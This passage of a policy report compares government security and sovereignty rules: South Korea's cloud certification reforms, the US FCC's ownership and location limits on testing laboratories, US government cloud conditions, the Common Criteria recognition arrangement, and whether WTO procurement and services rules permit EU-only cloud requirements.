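Domestic reasons fit the timing just as well. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon stopped all 709 systems there, and full recovery took 95 days. Two days after the fire began, the president ordered a fundamental redesign of the government's information systems, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). In May 2026 the NIS was also drafting guidance on classifying public data so that agencies could use more of it with AI and cloud services, as Park reported in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련* (2026). When officials announced the single review in April,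 they said it would spare companies a double procedure and did not mention the United States.

The fire, the trade commitment and the first proposals to reorganise CSAP all came in the last four months of 2025, so the dates alone don't show which explanation is better. The content of the reforms is more informative. Domestic demand explains the single review and the data classification well, since both would also help Korean providers, but it explains the control-plane rule much less well. Three Korean companies could already sell middle-tier services, and the government could have met much of the demand by buying more from them, as it did in the 2025 chip tender. The fire was a reason to keep copies at several sites, but those sites could all have been in Korea.

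The changes for sensitive data, by contrast, closely follow the American list of demands. BSA wanted Korea to drop its requirements on physical separation, local staffing, Korean encryption and data location for the low and middle tiers, and to accept international certificates. The draft almost fully meets the demands on staffing and encryption, partly meets those on separation and certificates, and rejects the one on data location. It also keeps personal data out of the lowest grade, against BSA's wishes. Trade pressure therefore probably shaped the middle tier, while domestic needs made a general reform urgent. However, agencies may want American AI services for sensitive data, which would be easier to supply with a control plane abroad, so domestic demand may also explain part of the middle-tier change.

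### Exclusion that a government can relax in steps

For the middle tier, the Korean rules have so far excluded American companies as completely as France's shareholding limits would have, but they are much easier to relax. Korea dropped physical separation for open data in 2023 and can now drop part of it for sensitive data without changing the rules for classified data. It has not had to declare the United States trustworthy. A government with an ownership rule has to judge a foreign company's home country trustworthy before admitting the company, as the European Commission would when approving countries for level 3.

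Technical rules are also easier for trading partners to challenge than rules about jurisdiction. Korea presented its encryption rule as a security measure, so American officials could answer that AES is just as secure. France can still object to American jurisdiction even if it accepts that Google's engineering is excellent.

The Korean rules, however, offer little protection from American jurisdiction. Microsoft's Korean data centres passed the low-tier audit while remaining under Microsoft's control, so the CLOUD Act still applies to the data in them. The 2026 draft would keep data in Korea but let foreign staff manage the systems around it, which could make an American order easier to carry out. To keep sensitive records out of reach of American courts, Korea would need a rule closer to France's on suppliers' access to data.

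## The United States' ownership rules for testing laboratories

The United States, which pressed South Korea to open its cloud market, has strict rules of its own on who may control the laboratories that test phones, cameras, routers and other radio equipment for the American market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides which laboratories may do this work. Since 2025 it has rejected those with ties to the Chinese state, and in October 2026 it voted to stop accepting any laboratory in China from December 2028. France's ownership limits apply to the company that wants the certificate, whereas the FCC's apply to the laboratory, so a phone maker may have to find another laboratory because of who owns the first one, even if nothing is wrong with the phone.

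### How a device gets approved

Radio equipment can interfere with other equipment, so makers must show that a device stays within the FCC's limits before they sell it. A laboratory measures the device's emissions and writes a report. A telecommunications certification body reviews the report and decides whether to certify the device. It also retests samples of products it has certified. Accreditation bodies reassess the laboratories and certification bodies at least every two years, but they do not consider national security, as the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) points out. For some equipment, suppliers can declare conformity themselves without needing a recognised laboratory.

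The FCC created this system in 1998, partly to free its own staff for enforcement. Mutual recognition agreements opened it to foreign bodies. The FCC takes part in eight, including agreements with the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and a group of Asia-Pacific economies. Under some of these, each side accepts the other's test data but not its certifications. Others allow a certification body in Germany, for example, to approve a device for sale in the United States. As of May 2025, the FCC recognised 39 certification bodies, 23 in the United States and 16 in seven partner countries.

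China has no such agreement with the United States, but in 2014 the FCC began to accept laboratories in countries without one if an accreditation body it recognised had found them competent. Three American bodies accredited these laboratories. By 2025, laboratories in China tested about 75 per cent of certified devices. A company that made earbuds in Shenzhen could have them tested nearby and send the report to a certification body in California. The FCC relied only on the laboratories' competence and had no promise from the Chinese government.

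### The 2025 rule

In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule against recognising any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include the governments that the Commerce Department lists as foreign adversaries, among them China, Russia and Iran. They also include companies on several other US lists, such as the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

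Under the rule, a prohibited entity owns a laboratory if it has at least 10 per cent of the equity or votes. This threshold is well below SecNumCloud's 24 per cent limit for a single foreign shareholder, but France counts every shareholder from outside the EU, while the FCC counts only those on its lists. A Japanese bank could own all of a laboratory in Texas, but the laboratory would lose its recognition if a Chinese state company bought 12 per cent. A laboratory in Shenzhen could keep its recognition under the 2025 rule if its owners were private investors with no links to a prohibited entity.

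The rule also required each recognised body to certify, within 30 days of the rule taking effect, that no prohibited entity owned, controlled or directed it. Within 90 days, the body had to report every holder of 5 per cent or more, from any country. A body that files nothing, or files false information, loses its recognition. The FCC expected this paperwork to cost each of the 706 bodies about $1,050 a year, and no more than $800,000 in total, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025). Garmin, the American maker of navigation devices, objected that a listed company may not know immediately who has bought its shares. In response, the FCC gave listed American companies 30 days to report a change in ownership from the date they learn of it.

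The FCC started to enforce the rule on 8 September 2025, when it opened proceedings against seven laboratories that the Chinese government owned or controlled, according to its press release (FCC, 2025). The recognition of four others had already expired. One of the seven was a laboratory of CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. The laboratory's recognition was due to run until July 2026, but the FCC withdrew it in February 2026. In other cases, the agency refused a new application or a renewal.

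By 30 April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to get it, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), although one name appears twice in its list. They include UL-CCIC and TÜV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), which an American and a German testing company, respectively, had formed as joint ventures with a Chinese state-owned inspection group. The rule therefore also reduced Western companies' business in China.

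*US FCC plan to bar Chinese testing labs* (Ma, 2026) reported that more than 600 laboratories remained and that most of those in China kept testing for the American market. In 2025, Chinese laboratories tested more than 82 per cent of newly approved devices. Their share may not have grown, since laboratories in the United States and in countries with recognition agreements had tested only about 16 per cent in 2024, so the Chinese share may already have been around 80 per cent. But the ownership rule had clearly not moved much testing out of China.

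### From ownership to location

In April 2026 the FCC began to favour laboratories by location. Devices with new technologies need an extra review by FCC staff, which typically takes two to six weeks. The FCC created a faster review for devices tested in the United States or in a "reciprocal" economy, meaning one whose recognition or trade agreement with the United States provides for equal treatment of each other's testers. It also decided to exempt some types of device from the extra review if they were tested in one of these places.

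Laboratories and certification bodies must now also report how many employees work on FCC testing or certification and where those employees are located. An American accreditation body had pointed out that someone employed by a laboratory in one country could do the work remotely from a foreign adversary country. China's market regulator called the requirement discriminatory under world trade rules, but the FCC replied that the provisions in question do not cover the accreditation of testers.

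The FCC did not adopt a proposal to bar certification bodies from reviewing tests by laboratories that share their owner, though it may return to the idea. A company can therefore still test a device in one subsidiary and certify it in another. This conflict of interest exists regardless of the owner's nationality, and an ordinary independence rule would address it.

The April order also proposed to stop recognising any laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement. The FCC considered milder measures, such as a fee of perhaps $20,000 for each device tested there, a longer wait or more audits. A trade group for American laboratories asked it to draft the restriction narrowly, according to Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted unanimously for the ban on 29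 October 2026. The ban takes effect on 1 December 2028.

The ban is based on trade reciprocity as well as security, and the two reasons do not always apply to the same countries. India, the Philippines and Thailand were among the countries without a recognition agreement in April, so their laboratories could lose recognition too, although the Philippines and Thailand are American military allies. Malaysia has a trade agreement that requires equal treatment of American testers. If the FCC looks only at where a laboratory is, a private Chinese testing company could move its equipment to Malaysia and continue testing there.

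### The Cyber Trust Mark

Ties to China also disrupted an American security label. The FCC created the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024 as a voluntary label for wireless connected products such as baby monitors and smart locks. Testers would check the products' cybersecurity, which ordinary radio tests do not cover. From the start, the FCC excluded companies owned by, controlled by, or affiliated with a foreign adversary.

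In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, a large American testing company, as lead administrator, to coordinate the other administrators and recommend test standards. In June 2025 the FCC began investigating the company's ties to China, including its laboratories there and its joint venture UL-CCIC. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the label, and the FCC had to look for a replacement.

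The worry was that China could put pressure on UL Solutions, an American company that was not Chinese-owned, through its business in China. A shareholding limit does not measure that exposure, which is also hard to avoid because large testing companies work near the factories, and many of the factories are in China. If the FCC excluded every tester with a substantial Chinese business, it would lose many of the most experienced candidates. In this case, American consumers had to wait longer for a label meant to help them avoid insecure products.

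### Is the security gain worth the cost?

Laboratories often receive confidential designs months before a product goes on sale, and an outside tester of an unreleased AI model would have similar early access. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that FCC chair Brendan Carr warned that Chinese laboratories could steal intellectual property or let insecure equipment into the country.

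The risk of theft is real for a device that a company designs in California, builds in Vietnam and tests in China, but much smaller for the many devices built in China, because the factory already has the design. The FCC did not show that a laboratory had leaked anything. Its April order cited how quickly Huawei, Oppo and Vivo imitated Apple's iPhone X, but that phone was already on sale.

There is better evidence that laboratories pass equipment they have not properly tested. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) started proceedings against a laboratory that had apparently submitted numerous false reports with copied results. Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* identified it as SLG-CPC, in Dongguan, China. The case concerned false results rather than ownership, and an honest shareholder list would not have revealed them. Retesting more devices would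 be a more direct remedy. Even an honest radio test is unlikely to find spyware, because the laboratory measures emissions and does not examine the software.

The FCC's argument about accountability is stronger. It can compel an American laboratory to answer its questions quickly, but it says foreign companies have used the international rules on serving legal documents to avoid penalties. The FCC worries that American law cannot reach its testers, which is the opposite of European governments' worry about their cloud providers. A location rule addresses the FCC's worry directly, whoever owns the laboratory.

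The ownership threshold may also be too easy to evade. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that a government can exert influence through shell companies, joint ventures and stakes below 10 per cent, and that China's national security laws can force companies to cooperate with its intelligence services (FDD, 2025). Those laws would apply to a privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen as much as to a state-owned one. In July 2026, the think tank asked the FCC to exclude laboratories in countries without a recognition agreement or similar arrangement and to widen its definition of foreign ownership (FDD, 2026).

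The 2025 rule cost little because manufacturers could switch to another laboratory in the same city. But under the 2028 ban, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many devices as in 2025 if the total number of devices stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Not a Ban—a Squeeze*, expects Americans to pay more for products such as robot vacuums. In April the FCC did not estimate the cost of moving tests to American laboratories, because the move was then voluntary. The two-year delay gives laboratories time to expand, but small manufacturers will still have to send prototypes abroad and wait longer for results when a design fails and needs retesting.

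China's commerce ministry also predicted higher costs and slower deliveries, and threatened "further necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The ministry said it had repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and that the United States had responded negatively. In an April FCC statement, Carr blamed countries that had "refused to commit to reciprocal treatment". If China already gives American laboratories little access, as Carr implies, it has little to take away and would probably retaliate in some other part of the trade.

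The 2025 rule therefore seems a reasonable precaution, since it was cheap and left most testing capacity in place. The case for the 2028 ban depends mainly on accountability and reciprocity. More retesting in American laboratories would probably catch more faulty equipment at a lower cost, but it would not protect confidential designs.

### Conditions on government clouds

The United States also applies sovereignty clauses to cloud providers. At the high level of its FedRAMP programme, providers must store and process data and run their services in the United States or in places under American jurisdiction. The lower levels have no such general rule, though an agency can add the requirement to its contract.

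The Defense Department goes further and requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or its outlying areas unless the department agrees otherwise in writing. At its impact level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, people with access must be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. At level 6, for data classified up to secret, they must be citizens with a security clearance, and the government also examines the provider's foreign ownership.

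These rules did not keep foreign engineers away from the department's systems. In July 2025 the public learned that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain those systems. The engineers were not allowed direct access, so Americans known as "digital escorts" entered their commands, often without enough technical knowledge to spot a harmful one. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the defense secretary banned the practice. The supervised access in ENISA's 2023 draft had the same weakness.

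American officials can fairly answer that their strictest conditions cover a limited class of data, while South Korea required local storage and staff even for open data. They would find it harder to argue that cloud security rules should never include such conditions.

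## Common Criteria: how countries recognise each other's security certificates

Governments that disagree over cloud certificates and foreign laboratories have accepted each other's security certificates for hardware and software since 1998. That year, agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which now has 36 member countries. It is named after the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. The arrangement isn't legally binding, so a company can't sue under it if a member refuses its certificate.

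### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation starts from the maker's claims. In a document called the security target, the maker lists the threats the product should withstand, the functions that counter them and the conditions the customer has to provide. Many makers base this document on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls or passport chips. Without a profile, a maker can pick narrow claims that are easy to meet.

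A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product for the certification body. BSI (2026), a certification report from Germany's security agency, is a typical example. EFR, a Munich company, makes a gateway that collects readings from household electricity and gas meters and sends them to suppliers. SRC, a laboratory in Bonn, finished evaluating it against the German profile for such gateways on 9 March 2026, and the BSI issued the certificate 11 days later. The certificate covers only version 2.00, and only if the administrators are trustworthy and the device is installed where the public can't reach it. The BSI gives no opinion on the strength of the encryption algorithms.

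The evaluation assurance level (EAL) determines how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. The last column gives the corresponding level in the EU's scheme, which depends on how strong an attacker the product must resist.

| Level | What the laboratory examines | Attacker's ability | EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Description of the interfaces, some independent tests | Basic | Substantial |
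| EAL 2 | Also the basic design and the maker's own tests | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL 3 | Also the security of the development site, with fuller tests | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL 4 | Also the detailed design and source code | Somewhat above basic | High |
| EAL 5 | Also a design description in a structured notation | Moderate | High |
| EAL 6 | Also a mathematical model of the security rules | High | High |
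| EAL 7 | Also a mathematical description of the design | High | High |

A maker can add individual requirements from a higher level, and the addition is usually marked with a plus sign. EFR's gateway is at EAL 4 with the toughest attack tests added. A higher level means only that the laboratory has checked the maker's claims more thoroughly. The Indian scheme's website, Common Criteria India, warns that it does not necessarily mean better security.

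### Issuing members, consuming members and the checks between them

Issuing members run a certification scheme and accept each other's certificates, while consuming members only accept certificates. A country that wants to issue them must document its procedures, and experts from existing issuing members then watch its certification body handle real cases to check whether its decisions are sound. This can take years. Poland joined as a consuming member in December 2018 and became an issuing member in February 2023, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

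After admission, experts from other members re-examine each issuing body at least every five years, in a procedure known as peer assessment. Unlike accreditation, it lets a government send its own specialists to read the files and question the officials whose judgement it relies on.

None of these checks concerns the nationality or ownership of the product's maker. For example, Spain's certification body certified a chip operating system from the Vietnamese company MK Smart at EAL 5+, although Vietnam is not a member (Biometric Update, *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets*).

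A member may refuse to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with its laws, particularly if the product would protect classified information. Recognition also does not oblige anyone to buy the product. The American scheme, NIAP, oversees evaluations so that commercial products are available for national security systems, according to its director (Rolf, 2025, *US NIAP Overview*), and it keeps its own list of products. The testing company atsec says in *One Year of EUCC* that it has completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the products made the American list. NIAP did not necessarily reject the others, since many makers of European identity cards would have had no reason to apply. South Korea is also an issuing member, but its intelligence service has required its own verification of security equipment for public-sector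 clouds.

### Why members lowered the limit in 2014

Under the arrangement's 2000 version, members recognised certificates up to EAL 4. The standard left so much to the evaluators that two competent laboratories could do quite different work at that level. In 2012 the members decided to build the arrangement around shared protection profiles, and the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* deals mainly with how to organise the writing of those profiles. BSI's *General statements on certification* describes the aim as making evaluations fully comparable and repeatable.

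The revised arrangement took effect in September 2014. Members now fully recognise a certificate if the evaluation followed a collaborative protection profile. An international group of governments, laboratories and companies writes each profile, along with detailed instructions for the tests. A profile can include checks up to EAL 4. Without one, full recognition stops at EAL 2, and Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* states that members should treat a certificate at EAL 3 or above as equivalent to EAL 2.

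EFR's gateway is such a product. ENISA (2026) lists its certificate at the EU's "high" level, but under the arrangement a Japanese ministry would recognise it only up to EAL 2, which excludes the source code review done in Bonn. The ministry could still read the German report and draw its own conclusions.

Repeatable tests had drawbacks. A certificate issued under a collaborative profile has to match the profile exactly, so it can't cover extra security functions or deeper checks. If a German customer wants more, the BSI issues two certificates from the same evaluation, one for international recognition and one for recognition within Europe. The profiles also take a long time to write. Sweden and Germany published the essential requirements for database software in October 2016, and the finished profile appeared in June 2020.

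### Deeper recognition among fewer countries

The second certificate falls under an older European agreement, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). Its parties, listed in SOG-IS (2010), are specialist agencies such as France's ANSSI and the BSI, which had worked together for years.

SOG-IS recognised certificates at higher levels than the worldwide arrangement did, but it too narrowed recognition as it grew. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes the changes. From 1999, ten countries accepted certificates up to EAL 7, but only from the German, French and British bodies and, from 2009, the Dutch body. In 2010 the members cut general recognition to EAL 4. They kept higher levels only for "technical domains", which at first covered smart cards and similar devices,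 and later also hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. Spain could issue ordinary certificates from 2010, but the group did not accept its high-level smart-card certificates until May 2013.

The BSI explains that evaluations at high levels depend more on the evaluators' knowledge and skill. For smart cards, the European agencies built up that skill with industry in working groups and regularly checked each other's work. This is practical among four or five bodies that all know the same attacks on the same chips, but it would be very hard among 18 bodies covering every kind of product. That is probably why countries agreed to recognise so much less under the worldwide arrangement.

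### The EU takes over from the agencies

The EU has turned this cooperation into law through its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. According to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, it builds on the SOG-IS framework that 17 member states already used. National schemes could finish certifications already under way but had to stop issuing new certificates by March 2026.

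The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bars makers from assessing their own products at either level. It also requires bodies that issue "high" certificates to undergo peer assessment at least every five years. The visiting team interviews the laboratory's evaluators about specific attack methods and grades any faults it finds. If a body doesn't correct its faults in time, the group of national authorities can publish a negative opinion, a more public penalty than agencies usually impose on one another.

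Under the Commission's draft of October 2023, EU countries "should end their participation in the CCRA" in the areas the new scheme covered, according to comments by Eurosmart (2023). Eurosmart marked the passage as a critical issue because it left no transition period. The final regulation lets member states continue existing arrangements "for a limited period". After that, a non-EU CCRA member such as Japan would need an agreement with the EU as a whole.

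The conditions for such an agreement are demanding but technical. The other country must have an independent public authority that can investigate and impose penalties, an independent accreditation body, and working procedures for handling complaints and reporting newly found flaws. For "high" certificates, it must also have a public certification authority and join a mechanism equivalent to the EU's peer assessment. The regulation sets no conditions on ownership, data location or foreign law. The Commission's 2026 proposal to deny certificates to high-risk suppliers would add a political question to any negotiation.

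No agreement of this kind exists yet. ENISA describes an interim solution from March 2025. CCRA members outside the EU accept EUCC certificates on the same terms as before if they come from public bodies that already issued certificates under the CCRA, such as the BSI. If a private company issues the certificate, the national authority has to oversee that individual case. The 16 EU countries in the CCRA continue to accept American and Japanese certificates, but the other 11, including Ireland and Portugal, have not committed to do so.

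### Who belongs and who stays outside

In August 2026 the Common Criteria Portal, the arrangement's website, listed 18 issuing members and 18 consuming members, which accept certificates but don't issue them. The issuing members include the United States, Japan, India, South Korea, Turkey and seven EU countries. Total membership rose from 28 in June 2017 to 36 in August 2025, but the number of issuing members was already 18 in January 2019. Since then, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have stopped issuing and Poland and Qatar have started, so all the net growth has been in consuming members, a status that requires little of a government.

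*Common Criteria*, a public database from sec-certs, held 6,995 certificate records in September 2026, including expired ones. Recent entries show that members use the standard differently. France certified identity-document chips at EAL 4+ and 5+ for five years, while the United States certified a Juniper network switch at EAL 1 for two years. The EAL 1 rating somewhat understates the work involved, because the profiles for network equipment prescribe specific tests.

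China and Russia are the most important non-members. Both have national versions of the same ISO standard, but that has evidently not been enough for them to join. China certifies security products through its own bodies and grades information systems under a separate protection scheme. Russia's technical security agency, FSTEC, certifies products under its own requirements. To become issuing members, both governments would have to let foreign officials inspect their certification work, and the existing members would have to trust what those inspections showed.

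### Slow evaluations and doubtful benefits

The arrangement's survival does not prove that its certificates are worth much. The British government, one of the five founders, stopped issuing them in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained on the arrangement's website that evaluating individual products could contribute to security, alongside good system design and a quick response to threats. But it said that the relevance of such evaluation was "diminishing" and that few British buyers or developers wanted it. Britain still accepts other members' certificates, which is cheaper than producing its own.

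Evaluations commonly take months, and at higher levels can take more than a year, while software makers may have to fix a flaw within days. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change that requires re-evaluation. Customers may therefore have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version that isn't certified. For EFR's gateway, even firmware updates must be certified before release. The BSI made the gateway's certificate valid for eight years, which is unusually long. Certifying every update is reasonable for a sealed device that does one job for that long, but it is a poor fit for products that change every month.

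Certified products can also have serious flaws. In October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs Canada's scheme, included a notice about three vulnerabilities in Citrix NetScaler products in its Common Criteria bulletins. The Centre recommends certified products because they reduce risk, but says that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Evaluators examine particular versions and functions of a product, so one set of flaws doesn't show that they were careless.

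A failure in 2017 is harder to excuse, because it involved smart cards, the field in which European agencies trusted each other most and tested most deeply. Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that certified chips from the German maker Infineon generated encryption keys so weak that an attacker could calculate the secret key. Estonia had to block the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. Through mutual recognition, the missed flaw spread to every country that relied on the chips' security certificate, though separate national evaluations might not have caught it either.

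There is little public evidence on the overall benefit of certification, because measuring it would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones over several years. The British judgement therefore deserves some weight, since the agency that made it had issued certificates for two decades. But the agency was judging the value of certification to Britain, and the governments that joined afterwards seem to have judged differently.

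### Low stakes, high trust or repeatable tests?

The arrangement may have lasted because recognition is limited to cases where the stakes are low or trust is high. Much of the record fits this explanation. Members can set certificates aside for classified information, and recognition at the highest levels survived only among a few close European partners. The members include both India, which issues certificates, and Pakistan, a consuming member, which accepts certificates but does not issue them. Their joint membership would be hard to imagine if recognition obliged either government to rely on the other's work for its military networks.

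Germany, Japan and the United States lowered the limit in 2014 because they couldn't tell whether an EAL 4 evaluation in one country involved the same work as in another. They left it higher where a shared profile prescribed the tests. Stakes and trust do not explain this change so well, since the countries had not begun to distrust one another. The position of American certificates in the EU became uncertain because the EU moved the decision on recognition from national agencies to Union law, which is not a matter of trust either. Comparable tests and regular inspection of each other's work look like the basic requirements, and trust then affects how much further a group of countries can go.

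The members also never had to agree on which suppliers to trust. Huawei has obtained Common Criteria certificates from European bodies. Sweden and the United States, both members that issue certificates, still keep its equipment out of their 5G networks under separate national rules, and neither had to challenge Huawei's certificates to do so.

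## Whether trade rules allow sovereignty clauses

Trade agreements limit which suppliers a government can refuse, although membership of the Common Criteria arrangement does not oblige it to buy certified products. Most of the governments in these disputes belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and have promised to treat foreign products and companies no worse than their own, with exceptions for purposes such as public order and national security. A rule that only EU-controlled providers may serve a ministry conflicts with that promise, so it is legal only if an exception covers it.

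### Which agreement applies

| Agreement | What it covers | Duty not to discriminate | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) | Technical rules, standards and conformity assessment for goods | Treat imported products no less favourably than domestic ones | A rule may restrict trade as far as a legitimate aim requires, and national security is a listed aim |
| Trade in Services (GATS) | Government measures that affect services, except purchases for government use | Treat foreign suppliers no less favourably, in sectors the country has agreed to open | Measures necessary for public order, if a fundamental interest of society faces a serious threat; security measures in wartime or another international emergency, or for supplying the military |
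| Government Procurement (GPA) | Purchases by listed public bodies above a set value | Treat suppliers from other member countries no less favourably, and ignore foreign ownership of local companies | Measures necessary for public order or safety; purchases of arms or purchases indispensable for national security or defence |

A complaint about the EU's plan to deny certificates to firewalls from high-risk suppliers would start with the TBT Agreement. The agreement does not cover cloud services or the specifications that governments write for their own purchases.

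GATS covers a rule about which clouds a private bank may use. It is little help to a foreign provider when the customer is a ministry, because government purchasing is exempt from the main WTO rules on goods and services, as the WTO explains. The GPA covers government purchasing, but only among its members, which include the EU countries, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China has not joined, so a Chinese provider has no claim under the GPA if a European ministry rejects it.

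One control test can therefore fall under two agreements. If the EU had adopted the 2023 draft of its cloud scheme, the GPA would have applied to a ministry that demanded the top certificate, and GATS to a law that made private power companies demand it. The Cloud and AI Development Act deals mainly with public buyers, but its Article 31 lets private companies in critical sectors make similar assessments of their own needs. The European Commission also expects regulated industries to copy the public requirements. If they do so by choice, a foreign provider has hardly any government measure to challenge. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the technology trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) warns that Article 31 could end up forcing companies to copy the requirements.

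### An EU-only rule for an interior ministry

Suppose the French interior ministry wants a cloud service for police records and accepts bids only from providers under EU control. An American company's German subsidiary, whose data centres and staff are in the EU, wants to bid.

Its lawyers would first check that the GPA covers the purchase. Each member lists the public bodies and services it has opened to foreign bidders, and a central government contract must usually be worth at least about €140,000 to be covered. A ministry's cloud contract would normally exceed that. Matthias Bauer writes in his brief for ECIPE that the EU and its member states have made full commitments on cloud computing.

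The next step is to compare how the ministry treats the bidders. Article IV of the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012) forbids treating one locally established supplier worse than another "on the basis of the degree of foreign affiliation or ownership", which is almost exactly what a control test does. Excluding Japanese and American owners alike is no defence, because the comparison is with a German-owned German company. South Korea's rules would be harder to challenge at this step, since domestic providers had to meet them too.

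The ministry therefore needs an exception, and Article III contains two. For purchases indispensable to national security or defence, a government may take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A measure to protect public order must actually be necessary, and it must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. A database of terrorism suspects could fall under the security exception, while records of traffic offences would probably need the public-order one.

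### Why the Commission chose "public order"

Recital 64, in the preamble to the Cloud and AI Development Act, affirms that the EU keeps its market open, subject to its commitments under the GPA and bilateral trade agreements. The Commission reserves the right to restrict access to public contracts under the GPA's public-order exception. It argues that dealing with critical dependencies, unauthorised access to data, technology leakage, sabotage and espionage is fundamental to preserving public order. Governments would therefore have to identify activities that matter for public order before requiring level 2 or above.

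The security exception would have been easier to invoke, but it covers much less. Few people would call a hospital's appointment system indispensable for national security. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states, which makes it an awkward basis for an EU-wide rule. The public order exception is broad enough to cover hospitals and power grids, but the EU would have to prove that its restrictions are necessary.

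The argument is weakest for level 1, which would apply even to public bodies whose work has no bearing on public order. The Commission says only that a common minimum would make the public sector less vulnerable to foreign access and disruption. This may not matter much if American companies can easily reach level 1. But Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, notes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that the level 1 condition on reporting software flaws may conflict with American law as well as Chinese law. If that kept American providers out of level 1, they would lose access to the whole public market, and the EU would have to defend a very large restriction with its weakest argument.

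### Is the exclusion necessary?

When WTO panels judge whether a measure is necessary, they weigh how important its aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then consider whether a less restrictive alternative would give the same protection. No panel has yet applied the services or procurement agreement to a cloud sovereignty clause.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group that favours free trade, thinks the EU would lose a GATS dispute over the sovereignty clauses in the draft cloud scheme. In comments to the US Trade Representative, ICLE argued that the clauses would break the agreement in two ways, by treating American suppliers worse than European ones and by setting a "zero quota" for foreign suppliers at the top level. It based the zero-quota argument on a case about an American ban on online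 gambling. It also argued that encryption, technical controls and outside audits could protect data without excluding anyone.

The GATS argument applies to a rule for private buyers and not directly to one for a ministry, but the same question about alternatives would arise under the GPA. In a brief that CCIA Europe commissioned, Bauer considered both agreements and also found the clauses disproportionate. He suggested admitting companies from countries whose data protection the EU considers adequate, or from countries that follow the OECD's principles on government access to data.

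The Commission considers that restrictions can be necessary and proportionate when foreign access or disruption threatens public order. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* defends Canadian sovereign cloud procurement on similar grounds, relying on the security, law-enforcement and public-policy exceptions in Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. That agreement has its own wording, so it offers the EU an analogy at most. The practical limits of encryption and audits support the Commission better, since neither fully protects data from an American order to the provider's parent company. A trade panel could not reasonably tell France to rely on these alternatives to protect the names of police informants.

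For such data, the Commission has the stronger case, but several features of the Act would help a complainant. One is that level 2 admits foreign-owned providers that have safeguards against foreign access. An American lawyer would ask why those safeguards are not sufficient at level 3 as well. The Commission could answer that a government may accept less risk for more sensitive data.

European control also doesn't guarantee immunity from foreign legal demands. CMS cites a Canadian court order requiring the local subsidiary of France's OVHcloud to produce account data stored outside Canada. According to Propp, OVHcloud has acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act, and Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can all compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. Ownership still matters, since a parent company in Seattle has more power over a provider than an American customer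 does, but these examples make it harder to argue that excluding every foreign owner is the only effective measure.

The conditions for admitting other countries' companies to level 3 are also hard to defend as protection of public order. Peters claims that no major technology-producing country meets them, "including the European Union itself". Propp does mention a case in which EU sanctions led an American cloud company to suspend service to a customer outside the EU. The conditions on market access are even harder to defend, because they have little to do with whether data is safe.

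A complainant could also look for signs of disguised protection. The Commission bases the Act partly on the EU's power to promote industrial competitiveness, and says it wants to use public purchasing to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Propp, OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15 per cent of Europe's public-sector purchasing closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive size. A government can have both security and industrial reasons for excluding foreign suppliers, but a panel would want to see that the security reason explains the extent of the exclusion.

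The extra points for contributing to the European technology industry look harder to defend under trade rules than the control test. The GPA bans "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Under recital 67, bidders could earn points for using hardware designed or made in the EU, which is very close to that definition. The risk of espionage does not obviously justify giving such points to a supplier of parking software. Unless the final text exempts contracts covered by the GPA, the points may be the easiest part of the Act to challenge.

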